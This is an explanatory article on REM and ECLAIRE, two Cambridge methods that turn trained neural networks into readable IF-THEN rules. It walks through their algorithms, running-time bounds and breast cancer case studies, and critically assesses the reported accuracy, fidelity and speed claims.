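# Rule extraction from deep networks by Mateja Jamnik and Zohreh Shams: REM and ECLAIRE

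## What it means to extract rules from a neural network

Rule extraction converts a trained neural network into a list of IF-THEN rules that a person can read and that give, as far as possible, the same answers as the network. A neural network is a chain of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before it, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs the result. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers their neurons produce for a given input are their activations. A network that takes 1,000 gene readings, with hidden layers of 128 and 16 neurons and two outputs, contains about 130,000 weights. A doctor could read all of them and still not know why the network put a tumour in one class and not the other.

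In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) surveyed 132 methods for extracting readable knowledge from opaque models. They describe the purpose as letting the people who build a model inspect how it behaves. Models that predict well tend to be hard to read, and extraction gets around that trade-off because the network can keep making the predictions while a simpler model explains them.

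### The researchers and their two papers

Two such methods came out of the University of Cambridge in 2021. *REM*, a preprint by Shams, Dimanov and colleagues (January 2021, revised in April), proposed a "Rule Extraction Methodology" for healthcare and tried it on breast cancer data. Its main component, REM-D, extracts rules from deep networks, which have more than one hidden layer. A second component, REM-T, extracts rules from decision trees and random forests, so that users can merge the two lists. Later that year, *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, by Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, presented ECLAIRE, which replaces the step that makes REM-D slow on large problems.

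Mateja Jamnik, a co-author of both papers, is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Cambridge and has worked for much of her career on automated reasoning, including reasoning with diagrams. Zohreh Shams, first author of the REM preprint, joined her as a research associate on a diagram project, which Shams describes in *Dr Zohreh Shams*. Shams now manages research at the London branch of MATS, a programme that supports AI safety researchers, according to MATS's *Zohreh Shams*. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga finished a master's degree at Cambridge in 2021 and began a doctorate there that year. In the Gates Cambridge biography *Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga*, he says his interest in the subject came partly from working at a machine learning startup. Lack of interpretability often kept models from being used, and he thought this affected healthcare most. He and Jamnik have since moved towards networks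 that reason through concepts a user would recognise. Their work includes a paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, listed in ML Anthology's *Jamnik, Mateja*.

Neither method seems to have reached a journal. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented ECLAIRE at XAI4Debugging, a workshop of the NeurIPS 2021 conference. The University of Cambridge's October 2025 list of Jamnik's publications includes ECLAIRE only as that conference paper and as a preprint. The list omits even REM's preprint, so the lack of a journal version there is only weak evidence that REM has none. A version of the REM work went to NeurIPS 2021 under the title *Interpretable Data Analysis for Bench-to-Bedside Research*, with an abstract close to the preprint's.

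### How a rule set decides

An artificial task from the ECLAIRE paper makes a convenient specimen. Each case has ten features, x1 to x10, all of them random numbers between 0 and 1. Round x1 and x2 to the nearest whole number: the case belongs to class 1 if the results differ and to class 0 if they match. The other eight features are noise. A correct rule for part of this task would be:

IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 THEN class 1

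Three more rules of the same form cover the remaining combinations. The IF part of a rule is its premise, and each comparison in it is a term. In REM-D and ECLAIRE, each term in a finished rule compares a single feature with a threshold, and AND joins the terms, so a rule marks out a box with sides parallel to the axes. Four boxes are enough for this task. Rules of this form can only approximate a slanting boundary, such as x1 > x2, with a staircase of small boxes, which is one reason rule sets grow long.

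The four rules above never overlap, but extracted rules often do, so a majority vote decides the class. Every rule whose premise is true for an input counts as one vote for its class. If a patient's readings satisfy seven rules for one tumour type and four for another, the rule set predicts the first. The votes are unweighted, so a rule supported by five training cases counts as much as one supported by 500. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues assign a default label to inputs that satisfy no rule.

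A single list of rules can provide both global and local explanations. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all inputs. A researcher can read the whole list to see which genes appear most often, and whether the rules for one tumour type require high or low values of them. A local explanation covers a single prediction, and here it consists of the rules that the patient's readings satisfied. Other rule-based tools, such as LORE and Anchors, give only local explanations because they describe the network's behaviour near one input. Most feature-importance methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, are also only local. Shams and colleagues criticise these scores further, citing earlier studies that found them fragile and open to manipulation, and user studies that found they do not necessarily help people understand a model.

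A list of satisfied rules shows exactly how the rule set reached its answer, but it explains the network's answer only indirectly. When the two models disagree, the rules explain an answer that the network did not give. Even when they agree, the network may have computed the answer differently.

### Decision trees and C5.0

Both Cambridge methods get their rules from decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is x1 greater than 0.5?". Each answer leads down a branch to another question or to a leaf, which carries a class label. Both methods build their trees with C5.0, J. Ross Quinlan's successor to his widely used C4.5.

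C5.0 works from the top down and picks each question by its information gain. The starting point is entropy, a measure of how mixed a group of cases is. If a share p of the group belongs to each class, then

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the classes. With two classes the entropy is 1 bit for an even mixture and 0 for a group that is all of one class. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after it, weighted by their size. Take 100 cases, 50 of each class, and a question that divides them into two groups of 50, with 45 cases of one class in the first group and 45 of the other class in the second. Each group has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53. C5.0 prefers questions with higher gain, then repeats the procedure inside each group.

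Every path from the top of the tree to a leaf becomes a rule, with the answers along the way as its terms and the leaf's label as its conclusion. A tree with 20 leaves therefore yields 20 rules before pruning. C5.0 prunes branches that barely affect the error, then prunes the rules according to how much they contribute to accuracy. Users can also limit the tree's size with the minimum split size, μ, which is the number of training cases C5.0 needs at a point in the tree before it can split there. Larger values of μ give smaller trees and fewer rules.

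An input follows only one path through a tree, so the untrimmed rules of one tree cannot conflict. Overlaps arise when C5.0 drops terms from a rule, or when a method pools rules from many trees, as REM-D and ECLAIRE do.

### Accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility

Accuracy is the share of test cases on which a model gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which the rule set gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. The two are easy to confuse, and a small calculation shows how much they can differ.

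Suppose a two-class network is right on 90 of 100 test cases and the extracted rules agree with it on 95, a fidelity of 95%. On the other five, the rules give the opposite answer. The rules' accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 85%, if the network was right on all five, to 95%, if it was wrong on all five. The same limits apply with more than two classes, but the rules can then disagree with a wrong answer and still be wrong.

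Whether fidelity or accuracy matters depends on how the rules will be used. Someone auditing a network already in use in a hospital needs fidelity, because rules that correct the network's mistakes would hide those mistakes from the auditor. Someone who plans to replace the network with the rules needs accuracy and can ignore fidelity. The Cambridge papers cover both uses and report both figures.

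Accuracy and fidelity can both mislead when one class is rare. Both papers use METABRIC, a public dataset of 1,980 breast cancer patients. One of its tasks is to tell two tumour types apart, and 91.3% of the cases are of one type. A rule set with no rules, only the common type as a default label, would be 91.3% accurate. Its fidelity would also be high if the network mostly predicted the common type. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore trust the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, more on this task. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case from one class higher than a random case from the other, with ties counting half. The empty rule set gives every case the same score, so its AUC is 50%, the same as guessing.

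Shams and colleagues define comprehensibility as the number of rules in a rule set and their average length, and the ECLAIRE paper measures it the same way. This is a reasonable stand-in as long as one remembers that it doesn't test whether anyone understands the rules. Two sets of 50 rules with four terms each count as equally comprehensible even if one uses familiar clinical variables and the other uses the expression levels of obscure genes. Voting adds to the difficulty, because a reader working out an answer by hand has to check every rule instead of stopping at the first match. Ciatto and colleagues similarly argue that even models with a reputation for being readable, such as decision trees, become harder to follow as the problem grows more complex. Both Cambridge papers also report efficiency, the time and memory that extraction takes.

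### Three families of methods

Researchers usually classify extraction methods by how much of the network each method uses, following a scheme that Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle proposed in 1995. As Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe it, a pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules only from its inputs and outputs. TREPAN, from the 1990s, is an example. The simplest pedagogical method runs the training cases through the network, replaces their true labels with the network's predictions, and uses C5.0 to learn rules from the relabelled data. The Cambridge researchers call this PedC5.0 and use it as a baseline.

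A decompositional method uses the activations of a network's hidden layers. CRED, which Makoto Sato and Hiroshi Tsukimoto published in 2001, does this with decision trees but handles only networks with a single hidden layer. DeepRED later extended the approach to deeper networks, and REM-D is an optimised version of DeepRED. Eclectic methods combine the decompositional and pedagogical approaches. One example is RX, a clustering-based method from 2006. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, eclectic methods either assume a single hidden layer or require control over how the network is trained, so they can't be used to explain a deep network that has already been trained.

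A pedagogical method has no such restrictions. It works on any model that returns an answer, and it needs only one round of tree building. A decompositional method therefore needs some advantage to justify the extra work, and it is not obvious that it has one. The hidden activations are computed only from the input, so they hold no information about a case that the input lacks. Any advantage must come from presenting the same information in a form that a tree-building algorithm can use more easily.

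Shams and colleagues expect a benefit from using hidden layers because networks filter out noise and build up representations in stages, with each layer combining what the previous one found. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add a statistical argument. Each hidden layer provides another version of the training set, describing the same cases with different numbers. Learning rules from several layers might therefore improve stability, much as random forests do by training many trees on varied samples of the data.

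In the rounding task, half of all cases belong to class 1 whatever the value of x1, because x2 is as likely to round up as down. Splitting on x1 or x2 alone therefore has an expected information gain of zero at any threshold, so C5.0 has no basis for choosing them over the eight noise features, even though together they determine the class. Relabelling the data with the predictions of a good network, as PedC5.0 does, doesn't help, because the new labels follow the same pattern.

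A hidden neuron whose activation is x1 − x2 would divide this problem, which gave the tree builder no useful first test, into two that it can start on. The first is to predict the class from the neuron. Whenever the activation exceeds 0.5, x1 must be above 0.5 and x2 below it, so the case is in class 1, and a tree can find this rule with a single test on the neuron. The second is to predict from the input features whether the activation exceeds 0.5. It never does when x1 is at most 0.5, and it does a quarter of the time when x1 is larger, so the test "is x1 greater than 0.5?" has a gain of about 0.14 bits. The same test had no gain when predicting the class directly.

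Real neurons are rarely so tidy, which makes the second problem hard to solve exactly. An oncologist can't interpret a rule about hidden neurons until a method rewrites it in terms of input features, a step called substitution. Each rewriting relies on another decision tree, which approximates the neuron's behaviour and adds further errors.

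## REM: translating rules backwards through the layers, and its use on breast cancer data

Shams and colleagues designed REM for oncology and chose rules partly because they distrusted feature-importance scores. Botty Dimanov and Mateja Jamnik, who both worked on REM, had already studied how such scores can mislead. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues modified a trained model in a way that manipulated the output of many popular feature-importance methods but barely changed the model's accuracy. A developer who checked only accuracy and importance scores could therefore miss unfair treatment of some group. Extracted rules can also hide unfair treatment if it occurs in cases where the rules disagree with the network.

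Their main reason, though, was that rules are easy to combine. Oncologists routinely weigh gene readings, scans and clinical records together. REM's users can train whichever model suits each kind of data, turn every model into rules and combine the rules. Shams and colleagues would use a neural network only where it outperforms something more readable, such as a decision tree. Users can also add rules from medical guidelines. In one illustration, rules about gene expression predict a tumour's receptor status, and a rule based on a cancer staging manual then uses that status to work out the stage. Doctors could also inspect the rules and adjust them to fit their own knowledge.

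### From the output layer back to the genes

REM-D handles one class at a time. The rules in the following example are invented, but the network has the shape that Shams and colleagues used: 1,000 gene readings, hidden layers of 128 and 16 neurons, and two outputs. The task is to tell whether a tumour is ER-negative, meaning that its cells lack the oestrogen receptor. REM-D starts with a rule about the output layer:

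IF the ER-negative output > 0.5 THEN ER-negative

With u classes, the threshold is 1/u. For two classes this picks the larger output, but with three or more classes an output can pass the threshold without being the largest.

The next step is to restate the rule's only term using the 16 neurons of the second hidden layer. REM-D runs the training patients through the network, records those 16 activations for each patient, and labels the patient "true" or "false" according to whether the output exceeded 0.5. C5.0 then learns rules that predict the label from the activations. Suppose it finds a single rule for "true", involving two neurons, A and B. Its premise replaces the original term:

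IF A > 0.2 AND B ≤ −0.4 THEN ER-negative

REM-D must now restate two terms. For each term, it relabels the patients and trains another C5.0 model, this time on the 128 activations of the first hidden layer. If C5.0 finds two rules for A > 0.2 and three for B ≤ −0.4, each of the two can be combined with each of the three, so six rules replace the one above.

REM-D then deletes rules that no patient could satisfy, such as one that requires an age both above 65 and at most 46. It also removes redundant terms, so "age > 65 AND age > 67" becomes "age > 67". One more round restates the remaining terms as conditions on the genes themselves. REM-D does the same for the other class, pools the two lists of rules, and decides each case by majority vote.

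The errors in these replacements can build up. If each of four replacements were right for 95% of patients, and their errors were independent, all four would be right for only 81%.

### How the number of rules grows

Suppose a rule's premise has four terms and C5.0 finds five rules for each term. Substitution has to form every combination, so the one rule becomes 5⁴ = 625 rules. In general, a rule with y terms, each with z possible replacements, becomes z^y rules.

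The next round can produce far more rules because the premises have also grown. If each replacement had two terms, each of the 625 rules now has eight. With five replacements for each term, every rule would become 5⁸ = 390,625 rules, for a total of about 244 million before any deletions.

Shams and colleagues give this worst-case bound on the running time:

u × [(1 + (n − 1) + … + (n − 1)^k) × m n² + (k + 1)(x z^y + 2xy)]

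Here u is the number of classes, n the number of training cases, k the number of hidden layers and m the number of neurons or features in a layer. A class has at most x rules, a rule at most y terms, and a term at most z replacements. The long sum gives the number of C5.0 runs. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 splits, so each run can produce n − 1 new terms, each of which needs its own run in the next round. A single run takes time up to m n². The second half of the formula accounts for substitution and the two clean-up checks.

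The factor (n − 1)^k grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, and z^y with the number of terms in a rule. The bound grows only linearly with the number of features, which helps with gene data. For one of the breast cancer tasks, with 1,355 training patients and two hidden layers, the bound allows about 1.8 million C5.0 runs per class. But extraction typically took less than three minutes, because C5.0's pruning keeps the trees far smaller than the worst case. Shams and colleagues acknowledge that REM-D may still be infeasible on large datasets. They suggest limiting the depth of the trees, sampling the cases or features, and processing the classes in parallel, though parallel processing doesn't reduce the exponential factors.

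### DeepRED, and what REM-D changed

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016), had already extended CRED's backwards translation from one hidden layer to any number. Their most striking result came from a network they built by hand to compute whether an odd number of its eight inputs were 1. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED produced rules that matched the network on all the others. The pedagogical baseline, a decision tree trained on the network's answers, never did better than guessing. The hidden layers combined the inputs in stages, so DeepRED needed only the relevant combinations at each stage, while the baseline needed all 256 inputs. A network that has learned from data may not divide a problem so neatly. The baseline clearly beat DeepRED on an artificial task that suited decision trees.

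DeepRED failed to finish 65 of 141 runs. Of these, 54 exceeded a memory limit of about 10 gigabytes and 11 took more than 24 hours. Memory usually ran out during merging, when DeepRED combines the rules it has already learned and stored for every pair of neighbouring layers.

REM-D merges each new batch of rules as soon as C5.0 has learned it. This early clean-up saves memory and avoids training trees for terms that appear only in impossible rules. The other main change was to replace C4.5 with C5.0, because C4.5 is slower and tends to give larger, less accurate rule sets. Neither change removes the multiplication in the substitution step. Shams and colleagues did not run DeepRED for comparison, citing its demands on time and memory. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later re-ran both breast cancer tasks and found that REM-D was faster than a C5.0 version of DeepRED.

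### Merging and ranking rules

REM-T is much simpler. It turns each branch of a decision tree, or of every tree in a random forest, into a rule. These rules vote alongside the ones from REM-D.

REM can also rank rules so that a clinician sees the most useful ones first. If a rule covers c training cases that it classifies correctly and w that it gets wrong, its basic score is

(c − w)/(c + w) + c/(w + 4) + c/length,

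which favours accurate, widely applicable and short rules. A rule that uses a feature the clinician considers important gets a bonus, which was 2.5 points in the main test. Because two parts of the score grow with the number of patients covered, the bonus mostly helps narrow rules. A five-term rule that is right for 200 patients and wrong for 10 scores about 55, so 2.5 points hardly matter. For a five-term rule that covers 10 patients, all correctly, the bonus raises the score from 5.5 to 8.

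Shams and colleagues tested the ranking with four genes that they picked at random to stand in for a doctor's preferences. Three of the four appeared more often in the top 70% of the rules once the bonus applied. The test confirms that the formula works as designed, but it provides little evidence about whether a doctor's knowledge would improve the rules. They don't report how the ranking affects accuracy.

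### Tumour histology

REM's two case studies both use METABRIC. The first concerns histology, the appearance of tumour tissue in pathology images. It tests whether gene expression, a measure of how active each gene is, can separate the two most common types of breast cancer, invasive ductal and invasive lobular carcinoma. The second predicts whether a tumour is ER-positive or ER-negative, which helps doctors decide whether to offer hormone therapy. Shams and colleagues split the patients into five parts, then trained on four parts and tested on the remaining one in each of five runs.

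| | Tumour histology | Oestrogen-receptor status |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,694 | 1,980 |
| Gene expressions used | 1,004 | 1,000 |
| Share of the commoner class | 91.3% | 76.1% |
| Network accuracy (mean) | 88.2% | 95.7% |
| Rule accuracy (mean) | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Fidelity (mean) | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| Number of rules (median, range) | 137 (6–240) | 103 (14–182) |
| Terms per rule (median) | 4.3 | 5.1 |
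| Extraction time (median) | 144 seconds | 101 seconds |

These results may slightly overstate performance. The researchers chose the network's design by its average score over the five test parts, and the minimum split size by the accuracy of the final rules. They don't describe using a separate group of patients for these choices.

Shams and colleagues point out that the rules predict histology about as accurately as the network does. Both are less accurate than always answering "ductal", which would be right 91.3% of the time because 1,547 of the 1,694 tumours are ductal.

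The researchers had reason to accept a lower accuracy. In training, they gave extra weight to the rare class, lobular tumours, which tends to make a network find more of them but also raise more false alarms. The network's AUC was 78.8%, against 68.6% for a decision tree and 60.6% for a random forest, though the forest had the highest accuracy of the three, 91.7%. So the network did learn something about the difference between the tumour types, and Shams and colleagues can cite these figures in reply to anyone who would rather train a readable model from the start. But they report no AUC for the extracted rules, so it is unclear how much of the network's ability the rules retain.

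The fidelity figure can't settle this either. A constant answer of "ductal" would agree with the network except where the network answered "lobular", and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. The network's error rate of 11.8% gives only loose limits. If the network found every lobular tumour, all its errors were ductal tumours that it labelled lobular. It then labelled 20.5% of patients lobular, and a constant "ductal" would agree with it on 79.5%. If it missed every lobular tumour, it labelled only 3.1% of patients lobular, and the agreement would be 96.9%. The rules' fidelity of 88.4% is between these limits, so it may be better or worse than that of an empty rule set.

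The rule sets varied widely in size. One run produced six rules with an average of 1.8 terms, and another produced 240 with an average of 6.6. The six rules were also more faithful to their network, agreeing with it on 89.1% of test cases, compared with 83.7% for the 240. Shams and colleagues suggest that some trained networks are more interpretable than others and therefore yield fewer rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the variation to the substitution step. Decision trees are sensitive to the data they learn from, and substitution multiplies the differences. A rule with four terms becomes 81 rules if each term has three replacements, and 625 if each has five.

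The content of the histology rules is more encouraging. The gene that appears in them most often is CDH1, which encodes E-cadherin, a protein that holds cells together. Nearly 80% of the lobular rules that mention CDH1 set an upper limit on its expression, and all the ductal rules that mention it set a lower limit. One published rule is "IF CDH1 > 0.4 AND OTUD6B > 0.35 THEN ductal", with expression scaled from 0 to 1.

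This agrees with established biology. Cancer researchers widely regard the loss of E-cadherin as the defining feature of lobular carcinoma, according to the review *Structure-Based Drug Discovery for Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*. *Unique Molecular Alteration of Lobular Breast Cancer* reports that about 50–80% of lobular tumours have an inactivated CDH1 gene. I read the CDH1 result as a successful sanity check rather than a discovery, because Shams and colleagues had added the gene to the inputs by hand. They started with 1,000 suspected breast cancer genes and added four whose expression was already known to differ between the two tumour types. The other three, MKI67, FOXA1 and PTEN, aren't among the 50 genes that the rules used most, so adding a gene didn't guarantee that the rules would use it often.

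### Oestrogen-receptor status

The receptor task is a fairer test, because always answering "ER-positive" would be right for only 76.1% of patients. The rules reached 92.1%, so they clearly captured much, but not all, of what the network had learned. Although Shams and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as just over 3%, the error rate rose from 4.3% with the network to 7.9% with the rules, or from about 17 mistakes to 31 in a test group of 396 patients.

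Larger rule sets were more accurate on this task. The three runs that produced more than 100 rules had accuracies between 92.7% and 94.9%, while the runs with 14 and 17 rules had accuracies of 89.6% and 88.9%. Shams and colleagues suggest that large rule sets contain very specific rules that are less likely to hold for new patients. That would tend to make larger rule sets less accurate, but their receptor results show the opposite, and the histology results show no clear pattern.

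They then added clinical information. A decision tree trained on 13 clinical variables, including age, tumour size and treatment, was 81% accurate on its own and gave a median of 29 rules. Pooling these with the gene rules raised accuracy from 92.1% to 93.3%, or about five more patients classified correctly out of 396, and raised the median number of rules from 103 to 133. Most of the gain came from the two runs with very few gene rules, which each improved by more than two percentage points, while the other three improved by at most one.

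Some of the clinical variables may partly reveal the receptor status that the rules are meant to predict, because doctors use receptor status to choose treatments and the 13 variables include chemotherapy and hormone therapy. In METABRIC, patients with ER-negative tumours and affected lymph nodes received chemotherapy, while those with ER-positive tumours did not, according to *MRPS23 amplification and gene expression in breast cancer*. The published decision tree first splits on a variable labelled "CT", presumably chemotherapy. A rule that infers receptor status from treatment would be of little use for a patient whose doctors have not yet chosen a treatment.

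### Use by doctors

Shams and colleagues report no trial in which clinicians used REM. They give an example explanation for one patient, listing four rules that the patient satisfied, all for ductal carcinoma. The patient is hypothetical, and the gene readings are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the example shows the format of an explanation but does not test it on a realistic case. The researchers also concede that the absolute expression values in the rules may mean little biologically, though a consistent pattern of high or low values can be informative.

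They propose that doctors could change a patient's details and see how the prediction changes, for example by lowering the body mass index to check whether losing weight would improve the outcome of treatment. Neither case study included body mass index. The rules also describe only associations in the training data, so lowering the index may change the prediction even if losing weight would not help the patient.

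## ECLAIRE: replacing whole premises at once, and how far it scales

REM-D's rules multiply because it restates each term of a premise separately and then combines the results. ECLAIRE (Efficient CLAuse-wIse Rule Extraction), developed by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, avoids this by restating the whole premise at once. It also goes from each hidden layer straight to the input features.

### The algorithm

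ECLAIRE needs a trained network and a set of samples, but not the samples' true labels. It has four steps:

1. Run every sample through the network and label it with the class the network predicts.
2. For each hidden layer, use C5.0 to learn rules that predict this label from the layer's activations.
3. For each of these rules, mark every sample "true" if it satisfies the whole premise and "false" if it doesn't. Use C5.0 again to learn rules that predict the mark from the input features. Keep the rules for "true" and give them the original rule's class.
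4. Pool the rules from all the layers and let them vote.

REM-D could turn a single four-term rule into 625 rules. ECLAIRE instead runs C5.0 once for the whole premise, and if that run returns five rules, those five replace the original. The run may well return more than five, because a whole premise can be harder to describe with input features than a single term. But each additional rule about hidden neurons only adds its own replacements to the total.

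A different problem arises when few samples satisfy a premise. If only 1% do, a tree that always predicts "false" is right 99% of the time, so C5.0 may find no rules for "true", and the hidden rule is then lost from the result. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues believe this kind of imbalance is why ECLAIRE performed poorly on a task with 26 classes, where each premise tends to cover few samples.

Every finished rule in ECLAIRE rests on two approximations, one for the class and one for the premise, however deep the network is. REM-D adds more approximations with each layer. ECLAIRE also handles each layer independently, so it can process them in parallel, whereas REM-D has to finish one layer before starting the next.

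Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute REM-D's erratic rule counts to substitution. They conjecture that ECLAIRE's counts are steadier because differences between decision trees add up instead of multiplying. On the rounding task, ECLAIRE's rule sets averaged 87 rules with a standard deviation of 16, while REM-D's averaged 3,337 with a standard deviation of 6,281. These figures fit the conjecture but don't isolate the cause, because each rule set came from a different network and a different split of the data.

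ECLAIRE's rules can change even when their number stays steady. *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023), which presents a later method that reworks ECLAIRE, reports that ECLAIRE produced different rule sets when only the random seed changed and the network and data stayed fixed. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) tested ECLAIRE on networks with one hidden layer and reports an accuracy of 99.5% in one test run but only about 65% in another with the same network design. A single hidden layer gives ECLAIRE only one set of intermediate rules, so no other set can outvote a bad one.

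### An example on XOR

The rounding task is a version of XOR ("exclusive or") in which a case belongs to class 1 if exactly one of x1 and x2 exceeds 0.5. No first split helps C5.0 predict the class, but one may help it predict whether the premise of a hidden rule holds. The following example illustrates this argument, which is not from the ECLAIRE paper. The paper describes the benefit more loosely as "an implicit data augmentation process".

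Suppose neuron A is high when at least one of x1 and x2 exceeds 0.5, and neuron B is high when x2 does. C5.0 can then learn this rule from the activations:

IF A is high AND B is low THEN class 1

Its premise is true in only one corner of the square formed by x1 and x2, where x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5. ECLAIRE marks the samples in that corner "true", which is a quarter of them, so the marks have an entropy of 0.81 bits. Splitting on x1 > 0.5 is now useful. The samples with x1 ≤ 0.5 are all "false", with an entropy of 0, and the rest are evenly mixed, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, so the gain is about 0.31 bits. A second split, on x2, separates the rest perfectly, and ECLAIRE adds the correct rule for that corner to its list.

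The example works because the hidden rule picks out one corner. If we replace B with a neuron C that is high only when both features exceed 0.5, the rule "IF A is high AND C is low THEN class 1" is true in both class 1 corners. Its marks are then identical to the class labels, so C5.0 fails again. REM-D would do better because it restates A and C separately, and each has a gain of 0.31 bits. After deleting impossible combinations, it would keep exactly the two correct rules. Restating whole premises can therefore lose some of the benefit of hidden layers.

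Both situations occur in a tiny network that Trieu and Son trained on the four possible inputs of XOR. One neuron in the second hidden layer separated the two classes completely, so ECLAIRE would still have to solve the original problem after finding a rule about that neuron. A neuron in the first hidden layer was at its lowest only when both inputs were 0 and at its highest only when both were 1, so each extreme identifies a single input pair. Pooling the layers gives ECLAIRE a chance to find the useful layer.

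Tree builders that choose one question at a time are known to handle XOR poorly. Blanc, Lange and Tan note in *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) that the best tree for XOR has only four leaves. A builder that picks features by their correlation with the label may need a tree exponentially large in the number of features before it beats guessing. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves a similar result for limited training data, but with ten features the proof covers only training sets of five samples or fewer.

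So theory alone doesn't explain why C5.0 and PedC5.0 found no rules at all from 800 training samples. Trieu and Son used another program, Weka, to build an ordinary decision tree for the same task, and it was 84.4% accurate. A tree that keeps splitting on chance differences will eventually split on x1 or x2, after which the other feature becomes informative. C5.0's failure may be due as much to its pruning and feature filtering as to the task, which makes XOR a less convincing case for hidden layers than it first appears.

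### The bound on running time

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that ECLAIRE's running time grows only polynomially. Suppose the tree builder takes time of order N^a m^b to learn from N samples with m features. For a network with d hidden layers and at most m neurons or features in any layer, ECLAIRE takes time of order

d × N^max(3, a+1) × m^b.

For C5.0, a is 2 and b is 1, so the bound is d × N³ × m.

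The proof counts the work for one layer. A tree trained on N samples has at most N leaves, because each leaf needs at least one sample. C5.0 therefore learns at most N rules from the layer's activations, and none has more than N − 1 terms. For each rule, ECLAIRE does three things:

- It checks the premise on every sample, which takes time of order N².
- It runs C5.0 on the input features, which takes N²m.
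- It adds at most N new rules with at most N − 1 terms each, which again takes N².

The C5.0 run dominates. Repeating it for N rules gives N³m, and repeating that for d layers gives the bound.

For the histology task, with 1,355 training patients and two hidden layers, ECLAIRE needs at most 2,712 runs of C5.0, compared with a limit of about 1.8 million per class for REM-D. The bound on its running time is still cubic in the number of samples, so doubling the samples can multiply the running time by eight. ECLAIRE can also produce up to N² finished rules per layer, far more than anyone could read. The numbers of layers and features matter less, but Hemker and colleagues still name them as the main limitation of methods like ECLAIRE, including their own.

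### The tests

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D and a C5.0 version of DeepRED on six tasks: XOR, the two METABRIC tasks, two particle physics tasks (MAGIC and MiniBooNE) and a letter recognition task. In MAGIC, the network classifies whether a simulated telescope signal comes from a gamma ray or from background radiation. In MiniBooNE, it classifies whether a recorded event involves an electron neutrino. In the letter recognition task, it identifies a capital letter from 16 measurements of its image.

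The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, as in the REM study, so each result is an average over five networks. They ran all the experiments on a four-core 2016 MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory and stopped any that took longer than six hours. The networks were small and fully connected, so each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. The largest had about 130,000 weights.

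For each method, the researchers tried several minimum split sizes and reported the one whose rules did best on the test data. This makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new data. On the METABRIC tasks it favours ECLAIRE in particular, because the researchers tried 14 settings for it and three for REM-D.

| Task | Samples × features | Hidden layers | Minimum split size, ECLAIRE / REM-D | Seconds, ECLAIRE / REM-D | Memory in GB, ECLAIRE / REM-D |
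|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 × 10 | 64, 32, 16 | 2 / 33 | 4 / 116 | 0.5 / 0.8 |
| Receptor status | 1,980 × 1,000 | 128, 16 | 5 / 5 | 61 / 155 | 9.5 / 7.3 |
| Histology | 1,694 × 1,004 | 128, 16 | 9 / 5 | 54 / 129 | 4.8 / 11.7 |
| MAGIC | 19,020 × 10 | 64, 32, 16 | 50 / 700 | 58 / 356 | 1.3 / 8.5 |
| MiniBooNE | 130,065 × 50 | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 0.08% / 2.5% of samples | 2,931 / 2,981 | 3.6 / 20.0 |
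| Letters | 20,000 × 16 | 128, 64 | 8 / 30% of samples | 473 / 1,577 | 2.8 / 37.9 |

DeepRED was slower than REM-D on all six tasks. In two of REM-D's results, either the average or the standard deviation must be a misprint. Its running time on receptor status is listed as an average of 155 seconds with a standard deviation of 773 seconds, but five running times with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 346 seconds. Its memory use on XOR has the same problem.

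On METABRIC's receptor status task, ECLAIRE used less memory than DeepRED but more than REM-D, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to the overhead of parallel processing. On the histology task, it used less than REM-D. Their own figures therefore contradict their statement that ECLAIRE used more memory than both methods on both tasks.

The code for these experiments is part of *REMIX*, the researchers' open-source library. It includes ECLAIRE, REM-D, REM-T, PedC5.0 and the C5.0 version of DeepRED, and works with networks built in Keras. It requires Python 3.5 to 3.8 and the statistics program R, which supplies C5.0. A browser tool shows which features and terms the rules use most, displays the rules behind a single prediction, and lets users delete rules. Users can also weight each rule's vote by its accuracy or confidence instead of counting all rules equally. In a sample log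 in the documentation, which reproduces the XOR results, extraction took 3.7 to 4.6 seconds per network and produced 76 to 119 rules.

### "Orders of magnitude"

In their abstract, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that ECLAIRE uses "orders of magnitude less computational resources" than earlier methods. At the settings in the table, it was 28 times faster than REM-D on XOR, about six times faster on MAGIC, and two to four times faster on receptor status, histology and letters. On MiniBooNE the two methods took about the same time, at 49 and 50 minutes. The largest speedup was over DeepRED on XOR, where ECLAIRE was 94 times faster.

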